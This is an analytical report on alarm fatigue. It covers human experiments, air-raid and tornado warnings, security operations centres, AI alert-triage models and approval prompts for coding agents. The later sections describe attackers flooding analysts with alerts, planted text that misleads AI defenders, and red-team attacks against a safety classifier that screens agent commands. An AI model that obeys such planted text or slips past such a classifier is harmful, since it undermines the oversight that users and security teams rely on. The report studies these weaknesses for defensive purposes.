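In the first experiment, 35 people worked with alarms that were true half the time or less. Sixteen ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered every one. Nearly everyone answered the alarms when at least 70% were true. The 16 who ignored the alarms made the right choice under the pay scheme, because rewards and penalties were equal and an alarm was worth answering only if it was more likely true than false. They also completed more orders, because the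 alarms no longer took their attention. This kind of cry-wolf effect is a sensible response to the incentives, and changing it requires changing the incentives or the information.

The second experiment let participants open a picture of the container that always showed whether it was bad, which took them away from the other task for about eight seconds. Ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Nobody ignored more than 90% of them, even when nine in ten were false. Participants made better decisions about alarms when the alarms were unreliable (98% correct when 10% were true) than when they were reliable (87% correct when 90% were true), because they trusted the reliable alarms and did not check.

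All this checking reduced the number of orders participants completed. They averaged about 61 in the conditions where half the alarms or fewer were true, compared with 75 in the first experiment. A rough calculation from the pay scheme suggests that the checking was worthwhile when 30% of alarms were true, but not when only 10% were. At 10%, checking every alarm in a block of 100 containers earned about 17 points more than ignoring them all, but completing 14 fewer orders lost 21 points.

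Participants seem to have minded missing a real problem more than acting on a false one. They accepted a 10% chance of being wrong when they followed a reliable alarm, but kept checking when the same 10% chance meant ignoring a real fault, even though the points were the same in both cases. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made a miss feel worse, or that people generally find it easier to forgive a mistake made by following an alarm.

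The fourth experiment is the most relevant to a headquarters in a crisis. With a third task to do, participants again ignored most alarms when 10% were true, and three of the 12 in that condition ignored more than 90%. Participants could check the alarms, but this did not help those who were too busy to do so. Making the check slower, in the third experiment, had much less effect, and only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of the alarms.

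Missed problems also quickly changed behaviour. In the second experiment, participants almost never checked a green light when 2% of green lights were wrong, but they checked about 40% of them when 7% were wrong. False alarms did not make them distrust green lights. After one missed attack, a defender may start checking on quiet nights too, which leaves less time for checking alarms.

The participants were students who worked for under an hour and risked a few euros. They made more decisions in a minute than a frontier post would make in a week, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The experiments are strong evidence of how people take reliability and spare time into account, but they reveal much less about what a frightened or exhausted person would do.

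### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect among American air traffic controllers at work. The controllers' system sounds an alert when it predicts that two aircraft will pass too close to each other. The researchers used aircraft tracks to work out which of 495 alerts were false, then compared this with what the controllers did. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres.

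Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, and the controllers at those centres were no slower to respond. They seem to have ignored the false alerts.

Controllers could do this because they watch the same aircraft that the system tracks, so an alert is a second opinion on traffic they are already following. They often turned an aircraft before the alert sounded. When the geometry of two flight paths made a conflict hard to picture, they depended on the alert more and complied with it less readily, as one would expect if their own view of the traffic protected them.

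The alerts were also not that unreliable, since 42% were true even at the worst centre. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995) in which people responded quickly as long as at least 39% of alarms were true, and slowed down only when 25% were. By that standard, none of the centres should have shown much of an effect. The air traffic study is therefore good evidence that skilled people with their own view of events can work with an alarm that is wrong nearly half the time. It is not evidence of how they would manage with one that is wrong 95% of the time, which is closer to what a watch for rare attacks would produce.

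Most defenders are also in a worse position than controllers. An officer watching aircraft on a screen can see where they are going, but one watching troops on a canal bank can't tell from their position whether they intend to cross, and the enemy may be staging what he sees.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After the Russian invasion of February 2022, the Ukrainian government sent air-raid alerts through a phone app as well as sirens. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, compared the movements of 17 million phones, about 60% of those connected in the country, before and after more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. They tracked each phone minute by minute from ten minutes before an alert to half an hour after it. People moved as usual before an alert and moved quickly once it came.

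Ukrainians responded most strongly in the first four months of alerts, and then their response fell sharply. Phone altitude data suggest that this was not just because they had found nearer shelter. In the early weeks, phones dropped in altitude after an alert as their owners went underground, but by the summer they hardly dropped at all. The response also fell just as much among people who were well away from home or already on the move, so the decline does not seem to be explained by people learning to stand behind two walls at home when they could not reach a shelter.

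Van Dijcke and colleagues also tested for the cry-wolf effect by grouping alerts according to how many recent ones in the same area had been false. The response fell about as much where few had been false as where many had, but it fell further where people had spent more time under alert in the previous three weeks. The researchers conclude that alert fatigue caused the decline.

That conclusion is reasonable, but their measure of false alarms may not match what residents experience. An alert covers a whole region, so even when a missile hits somewhere in it, nothing happens to almost everyone who took shelter. To them, nearly every alert looks false, whatever the regional record. The effect of time under alert is also ambiguous. It could wear out people's attention, or it could make them unwilling to lose more work and sleep by sheltering. Governments can also become reluctant to repeat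 a burdensome response.

Van Dijcke and colleagues measured how strongly movement after an alert was associated with fewer casualties early in the war. From this, they estimated that people's response to alerts prevented 1,269 to 1,617 casualties, equal to 35–45% of the casualties in their data. In one place they call this the share of potential casualties, but as a share of the casualties that would have happened without the response, it is about 26–31%. They also estimate that 8–15% of the casualties that did occur could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

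These figures assume that the early link between movement and safety was causal and stayed the same as Russian weapons and targets changed. They still make a strong case that the alerts saved many lives, but a weaker one that people were foolish to respond less. The data contain about 3,600 casualties in a country of some 40 million, or roughly 1 person in 10,000 over seven months. For someone living far from the front, stopping work several times a day might not have seemed worth it for a risk that small. Close to the front it plainly was worth it, and phone data show people there responding about twice as strongly as people 275 kilometres further away. Even there, the response had declined by the last months of the study.

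### Tornadoes, wildfires and a dam siren

Tornadoes are a cleaner test than war in one respect, because their timing does not depend on whether people have stopped heeding warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false. After allowing for other differences, an increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. They estimated that this did about as much harm as a comparable loss of warning time.

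Surveys have given mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take cover, although residents had little idea what their county's rate was. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such link. Respondents who thought more of the warnings were false were more likely to say they took shelter. Surveys record what people remember or intend, which may partly explain why the results differ from the casualty figures.

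If residents do not know how often their warnings are false, they cannot be using that rate to decide how much to trust a warning. Any effect of false alarms on them would have to work more like habituation, which does not depend on knowing the rate. Alternatively, places with poor warnings may differ in some way that the casualty studies did not measure. *False Alarms and Near Misses* argues that a high false-alarm ratio makes people less likely over time to act ahead of a hazard. This fits Simmons and Sutter's findings but is a stronger claim than the surveys support.

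*Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025), a preprint, uses phone data to track evacuations during the wildfires around Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. According to The Living Library's *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS*, the number of connected phones fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first alerts, and later messages had less effect. This resembles the behavior of Breznitz's volunteers, who mostly acted on warning A or not at all. The weaker response to later messages is poor evidence of fatigue, because few people were left to move after the first alert. Many people also left areas that had received no warning, and residents of richer areas left faster.

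A false alarm can make people more anxious. In January 2018 Hawaii mistakenly warned its residents of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct the message. In a UC Irvine study of Twitter posts, expressions of anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the all-clear, and some people stayed more anxious than usual for at least two days. Some did not know whether to believe the correction. One frightening alarm in a place that rarely has any may leave people more alert, as the first alarms do in the earlier model.

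Repetition had the opposite effect in Carnation, a small American town below a dam, where the warning siren went off falsely several times. A resident told Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that if the siren had sounded that day, she would have felt a rush of panic but waited to find out whether it was real. "Waiting is probably not the right decision," she said, "but I just don't trust it anymore." In Breznitz's terms, her fear would have been intact and her protective behaviour delayed. She would also have checked the alarm first, as Manzey's participants did when they could, but a flood may arrive before the check is finished.

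### What keeps people responding

Giving people a way to check an alarm has the best experimental support of any remedy. It works only if the check is quick, the person has time for it, and whatever causes a false alarm does not also mislead the check. In the simulated plant the picture of the container was always right, but in war the attacker may have staged both the alarm and what the check shows. In 1973, Israeli officers checked reports of Egyptian preparations by looking across the canal, and saw what looked like an exercise, as Egypt intended. Checking ammunition stocks or hospitals would have been more useful. Someone other than the overloaded duty officer should do the checking.

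Making each response less burdensome also lowers the threshold for responding. In Ukraine this would mean alerts that cover smaller areas and end sooner, although Van Dijcke and colleagues did not test such alerts. Telling people exactly what to do also makes it easier to respond. *Saving Lives During War* (FREE Network, 2025) describes a survey experiment with 2,006 Ukrainians in which a clear evacuation plan made a message seem much more effective, while clever wording made little difference. The experiment measured opinions of messages rather than departures, but it suggests that people who have stayed in a war zone know about the danger and lack a way out.

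Stating how likely the danger is lets people save their effort for the alarms that warrant it. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using forecasts and advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. This agrees with Bolton and Katok's result with students. When people cannot check whether an alarm is true, Manzey and colleagues recommend alarms that indicate several levels of likelihood.

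On a few occasions, mostly around national holidays, the Ukrainian government issued a nationwide warning based on credible intelligence in addition to the usual local alerts. Van Dijcke and colleagues found that people responded about 50% more strongly to alerts on those days than to similar alerts in the same period, when the general response was falling. Nervousness about the holidays themselves may explain some of the difference. The benefit would presumably disappear if a government issued such warnings every week.

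When there is no time to check an alarm and a miss would be disastrous, an organisation can take the decision away from the individual. Manzey and colleagues note that airlines require pilots to follow the cockpit collision-avoidance system, and that chemical plants have similar rules for their control rooms. They add that if more than half of a system's alarms are true, designers might as well automate the response. In defence, this approach suits sounding sirens or moving aircraft into shelters. It is a bad idea for anything an opponent could mistake for an attack, because a false alarm would then cause a real provocation with nobody to stop it.

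Of the remedies for false alarms, explaining them afterwards has the least direct evidence. Breznitz ran experiments on whether explaining the causes could restore a warning's credibility, and *False Alarms and Near Misses* advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism. The reasoning is sound, because an explanation lets people distinguish a faulty siren, which they should discount until it is repaired, from a postponed attack, which is no reason to doubt the source. An intelligence service often cannot explain a false alarm publicly without revealing how it got its information, so its warnings may lose credibility that a weather service could have kept.

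## Alert fatigue and shifting baselines in computer security

The analysts who guard computer networks work under much the same conditions that led participants in the simulated chemical plant to ignore alarms. Most alerts are false, and there is too little time to check them. Analysts also depend on software to choose what they see. If that software keeps relearning what is normal from recent activity, it can come to treat the activity behind repeated false alarms as normal, much as a sentry gets used to them. A detector with a fixed rule does not adapt in this way, though the people who set the rule may loosen it.

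### How an alert reaches an analyst

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and responds to them. Sensors record events such as logins, file transfers and newly installed programs. A central system collects the records and compares them with hundreds or thousands of detection rules. One rule might match twenty failed logins in a minute. Each match adds an alert to a queue.

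*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 sorts the queue, tier 2 investigates what tier 1 passes on, and tier 3 looks for intruders whom no alert has revealed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody may look again at an alert that tier 1 has closed, so a real attack closed by mistake can continue undetected. Passing on a harmless alert takes time from the people who investigate real attacks.

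Security operations centres have little time to spare. For *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) worked with the US Army Research Laboratory to study one that normally received 1,919 alerts an hour, about 46,000 a day. It had enough analysts to inspect 1,920 an hour, so a surge of alerts or a few absences would leave a backlog. The centre considered an average wait of up to an hour for inspection ideal and anything over four hours unacceptable.

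### Why nearly all the alerts are false

Around 2000 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the base-rate argument to intrusion detection. According to Ndichu and colleagues, he found that when attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces more false alerts than people can handle.

Suppose a network logs 400,000 events a day and 40 of them belong to attacks. If a detector catches 99% of the 40 and wrongly reports 1% of the rest, only 1% of its alerts are real. Catching every attack event would add less than one true alert a day, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would make half the alerts real.

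Field measurements are at least as discouraging. Ndichu and colleagues cite a study of one large site that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to real attacks. At that rate, an analyst who examined 100 alerts a day would see a real attack about once every 100 working days.

Surveys give much lower figures for false alerts. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) cites two that put the share at 20% and 32%. The gap is probably mostly due to differing definitions. Many alerts are what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate. Survey respondents may not count these as false, though they take just as long to check. Military exercises pose the same difficulty, since a sentry who reports real tanks has made no error even if the tanks are only there for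 an exercise.

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of alerts that nobody examines. Ndichu and colleagues cite industry reports of growing backlogs, but few of the 87 core studies in their survey contain evidence from working security centres. The time spent on alerts that people do examine is better documented. A 2015 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found that organisations spent nearly 21,000 hours a year on false alarms, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

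Analysts cope by skimming for alerts marked severe, trusting the software's severity scores and writing rules that suppress whole classes of alert. Ndichu and colleagues warn that each habit leaves blind spots. Analysts in one interview study also thought their judgement got worse under a steady stream of false alerts. This is their own perception of alert fatigue, not a measurement of it.

### Does software habituate?

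A rule that reports twenty failed logins in a minute will do so the thousandth time just as it did the first. But if the failures come from a badly configured printer, someone will eventually write an exception for that printer or raise the limit to fifty. The security centre has then changed its reaction even though the software has not, and the exception stays in force after the person who wrote it has left.

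Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how such exceptions affect the number of false alerts and the share of attacks caught. He simulated a large technology company's network with 415,040 logged events a day and 26 types of attack. One set of detection rules produced 4,310 false alerts a day and caught 69% of the attacks. He then had the software record which rules went off for which users and machines during harmless activity, and suppress those combinations. False alerts fell to 62 a day, while the share of attacks caught fell only to 60%.

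No team could have handled 4,310 false alerts, so the exceptions were worth having. But tuning cut the detection rate on new types of attack by two-thirds. Exceptions that look harmless when tested on familiar attacks can therefore let new ones through later. Nobody in the simulation was trying to condition the rules, so an attacker who did might make the loss larger.

An anomaly detector's threshold can change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, a detector might report a server whenever it sends out more than 1.5 times its average for the past seven nights. Suppose a server that normally sends 100 units a night begins sending 200. The table shows when three versions of the detector would report this.

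| Night of the new pattern | Average of the past seven nights | Reports anything above | Running average | Fixed reference of 100 | Reference that may rise 1% a night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 2 | 114 | 171 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 3 | 129 | 193 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 4 | 143 | 214 | No alert | Alert | Alert |
| 8 | 200 | 300 | No alert | Alert | Alert |
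| 30 | 200 | 300 | No alert | Alert | No alert |

The running average gives three alerts and then stops. By the eighth night its limit is 300, so it would also miss a further increase that it would have reported a week earlier. It has the same weakness as a radar operator who compares today's interference only with last week's, as British operators supposedly did in 1942.

The detector's adjustment resembles habituation, with two differences. A person gets used to something that does no harm, while the average adjusts to any new pattern, whether it is a new backup schedule or a theft of data. The average also returns to 100 by itself after seven ordinary nights, whereas a muted rule stays muted until somebody remembers to turn it back on.

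Defenders can limit the drift by keeping a fixed reference, such as a month of activity that they have checked for intruders. This catches slow growth as well as sudden jumps, but it goes out of date. If the server's legitimate traffic doubles, the fixed reference will raise a false alert every night, and a tired analyst may switch it off. Limiting how fast the reference can move is a compromise. In the table, this produces 29 alerts instead of three before the pattern becomes normal, but the extra alerts help only if someone responds to them.

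It also helps to leave any night that raised an alert out of the average until someone has judged it. This depends on careful judgement. If an analyst tired of false alarms closes the alert as harmless without looking, the pattern enters the average and the software becomes less likely to flag it again.

Separate detectors are useful if they measure different things. One might track how much data a server sends, another where the data goes, and a third who logged in beforehand. A new backup schedule would set off only the first. In Canale's simulation, combining weak signals about linked users and machines raised the detection rate from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several kinds of system, without exceeding ten false alerts a day. He did not test shifting baselines, but an attacker trying to make such a combination look normal would have to do so in several places at once.

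### Attackers who use up attention

An attacker can also raise alerts on purpose to keep analysts busy. Conditioning makes people stop believing alarms, but a flood of alerts can succeed even when analysts believe every one, because they don't have time to check them.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models the control room of an industrial plant, where an attacker mixes real attacks with feints that take few resources. The operator can't tell them apart without an inspection, and new alerts may distract him into abandoning one half done. Huang and Zhu assume that he works most efficiently under moderate stress, an idea from a 1908 psychology experiment. In the model, risk grows with the product of how often alerts arrive and how long each takes to inspect, so halving the inspection time helps as much as halving the number of alerts.

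Their remedy is software that makes some new alerts less noticeable while the operator finishes the current one. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error, to choose how many alerts to play down, from none to three. In simulated shifts the best choice was always three, which cut the expected loss by 16–20%, depending on the kind of alert. Three was the most the software could choose, so playing down more alerts might have cut the loss further.

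When feints required very few resources and made up more than 80% of the alerts, the software gave no benefit. No human operators took part, and the inspection times and losses came from earlier literature and estimates. The model is good at showing why an uninterrupted inspection can be worth more than glancing at every alert, but the 20% is not a forecast for a real control room.

Shah and colleagues asked how many extra alerts a centre can handle. In their game, the defender can make up to 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks, mostly by paying for overtime. The attacker can add a limited number of alerts and can see both the backlog and how many extra inspections remain. The researchers trained the defender's software to decide when to use the extra inspections, then trained a second program to attack it.

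When the attacker and defender had equal budgets, the average wait never exceeded three hours, within the four-hour limit, even in the worst of 500 simulated fortnights. When the attacker had 10% more alerts than the defender had inspections, the wait exceeded that limit in 22% of hours, even though the attacker could send only a limited number of alerts each day. They also proved that, if analysts work at a constant rate, a simple rule of clearing whatever exceeds a set backlog will very probably protect a defender whose reserve is at least as large as the attacker's budget. No policy can protect a defender whose reserve is 4,800 inspections (a sixth of the total) smaller than that budget.

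The researchers then gave the attacker more freedom in how it divided up its alerts. The defence responded to small disturbances with far more inspections than they needed, ran out of reserve and let the wait exceed four hours in 12% of hours. After further training against this attacker, the defence tolerated a slightly larger backlog and kept the wait under two hours 95% of the time. An army that mobilises fully for every border incident has the same problem, and it too needs to keep a reserve and be patient about using it.

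*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* deals with choosing which alerts to inspect when there are always too many. If analysts follow a fixed order of priority, an attacker who knows the order can stick to the kinds of attack they rarely reach, so the defender has to vary its choices at random. To find good probabilities for these choices, the researchers had one program compute the best attack on the current defence and another the best defence against the current attacks, and repeated this until neither could improve much. In tests on network intrusion data and fraud detection, the method beat the alternatives against the strong attacker they assumed, and in nearly all cases when they relaxed their assumptions.

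All these attackers are present and well informed, and Galinkin and colleagues think that planning for such an opponent has a drawback. In their game, false alerts occur at random on a network and there may be no attacker at all, in which case any response wastes resources. The defender compares the number of alerts with what noise alone would produce, and acts only when the excess makes an attacker likely enough. Galinkin and colleagues found that defensive programs trained against an all-knowing attacker learned worse policies than those trained against one who had to discover the network as he went. A defender who assumes the worst will spend much of his time responding to false alarms, although assuming too little could do more harm if the attacker turns out to be well informed.

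### Language models that screen alerts

By 2026 researchers were testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as tier 1 analysts. A model can read an alert, search the logs for related activity and decide whether to close the alert or pass it on. It doesn't get bored, but it makes its own mistakes.

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network, including a multi-stage attack, through a working security system. They gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from the attack, one at a time to a model that had to find its own evidence. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work, such as taking a majority vote of several attempts or having the model check its own answer. All five missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%.

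The search records explain much of this. The models often treated an empty search result as a reason to close an alert, although it showed only that one search had found nothing. They also searched no harder before closing an alert than before passing it on. Having a model review its own work made its decisions worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

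The researchers then built a system, AIDA, in which one part proposes a decision, a second challenges it by reasoning separately from the same evidence, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it on to analysts. AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%) and passed on 18.4% of all alerts, including only about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless ones.

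This is a large improvement, but the sample was easier to sort than alerts from a real network. Two rules about web server errors accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and for none of the harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody would know this in advance, and on another network such errors might be mostly harmless, but the test provides little evidence about subtler attacks. Attacks were also far more common in the sample than in practice. If AIDA wrongly passes on 1.2% of harmless alerts and only 1 alert in 10,000 is real, analysts would still receive about 120 false alerts for each true one, which is far fewer than 10,000 but still the problem Axelsson described.

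Canale found the same weakness in his simulated company. A language model removed 90% of the false alerts it was given but erased 31–44% of the attacks, leaving analysts with no alert about them. He got better results when fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and the model could close others only when it was very confident. With Google's Gemini 4, the system found 61% of the attacks and raised 5.8 false alerts a day, and the model erased none of the 25 attacks that the rules left to it.

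Twenty-five attacks is a small sample, because a model that erased one attack in ten would still erase none of 25 about 7% of the time. When Canale ran three fresh simulations, Gemini erased four attacks. The system found only 17% of attacks of the types he had kept out of the tuning. He works alone, and his network is artificial, with better records than most companies keep. On a real set of login records, his systems only once found the simulated intruders with ten or fewer false alerts a day.

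Training can also make a model dismiss more alerts. Canale took a small model that closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar attacks and trained it further by reinforcement learning. In all six attempts the share rose, to between 43% and 86%. When the model was instead given a second round of ordinary training on labelled examples, the share fell to 13%, so the result depends on how the model is trained.

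No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model discounts a source after repeated false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues could not have found this effect, because their systems started afresh with each alert. It could arise where a system shows the model how analysts closed similar alerts before, or where a company trains a model on those past decisions. Researchers could easily test for it by giving a model the same alert with histories of zero, five or fifty false alarms from the same sensor, and varying whether the new alert contained a sign that the earlier ones lacked. Some discounting would be correct, as Laplace's rule implies, but ignoring the new sign would be harmful.

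There is more evidence about defenders acting on false signs. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four AI models each respond to 40 simulated break-ins. The models could cut machines off from the network, block websites and reset accounts. Some of the emails and records they read contained text the attacker had planted to mislead them. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also took at least one wrong action in 45–82.5% of incidents, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 acted in every incident, on average after about four of the 15 available steps, and had the highest error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and had the lowest.

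Only 38–54% of the four models' actions came after they had checked trustworthy evidence about the machine or account concerned. Newer models have replaced these four. Every incident in the test contained a real attack, so the results can't show how often a model would act when nothing was wrong. They suggest that an attacker could use a defender's automatic responses to shut down the defender's own services, which would be a small version of a false alarm that provokes a strike.

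The models that sorted alerts missed too much, and the ones that could isolate machines acted too soon. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differed, but the tools each model had may explain part of the difference. Closing an alert or blocking something is an easy way for a model to finish its task. A security centre that uses both kinds of model could see both errors.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

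People now also face a stream of alerts from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these permission requests. That figure alone does not prove fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. These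 users had permanently raised the threshold for being asked, as analysts do when they mute a noisy alert rule.

The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests.

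The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation or fatigue, although testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest. But five in six missed the command even near the start, before either could have built up much in that session. Some may already have had the habit, and others may not have understood the command or may have cared little about a computer that was not theirs. Limiting the number of requests would therefore solve only part of the problem.

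Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, checks each command with a classifier, a program that sorts commands into acceptable and dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions. Testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so using both checks would have caught 943, a small gain because the testers approved almost everything.

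The developer ran this study on its own product and had a commercial reason to reduce interruptions. The commands were also blatant, so the 89% may not hold for subtler ones. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to get past it, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

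Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger, but they must have read them. Plans also come up less often and take some thought, which are good reasons to ask for a person's approval only on decisions of that size.
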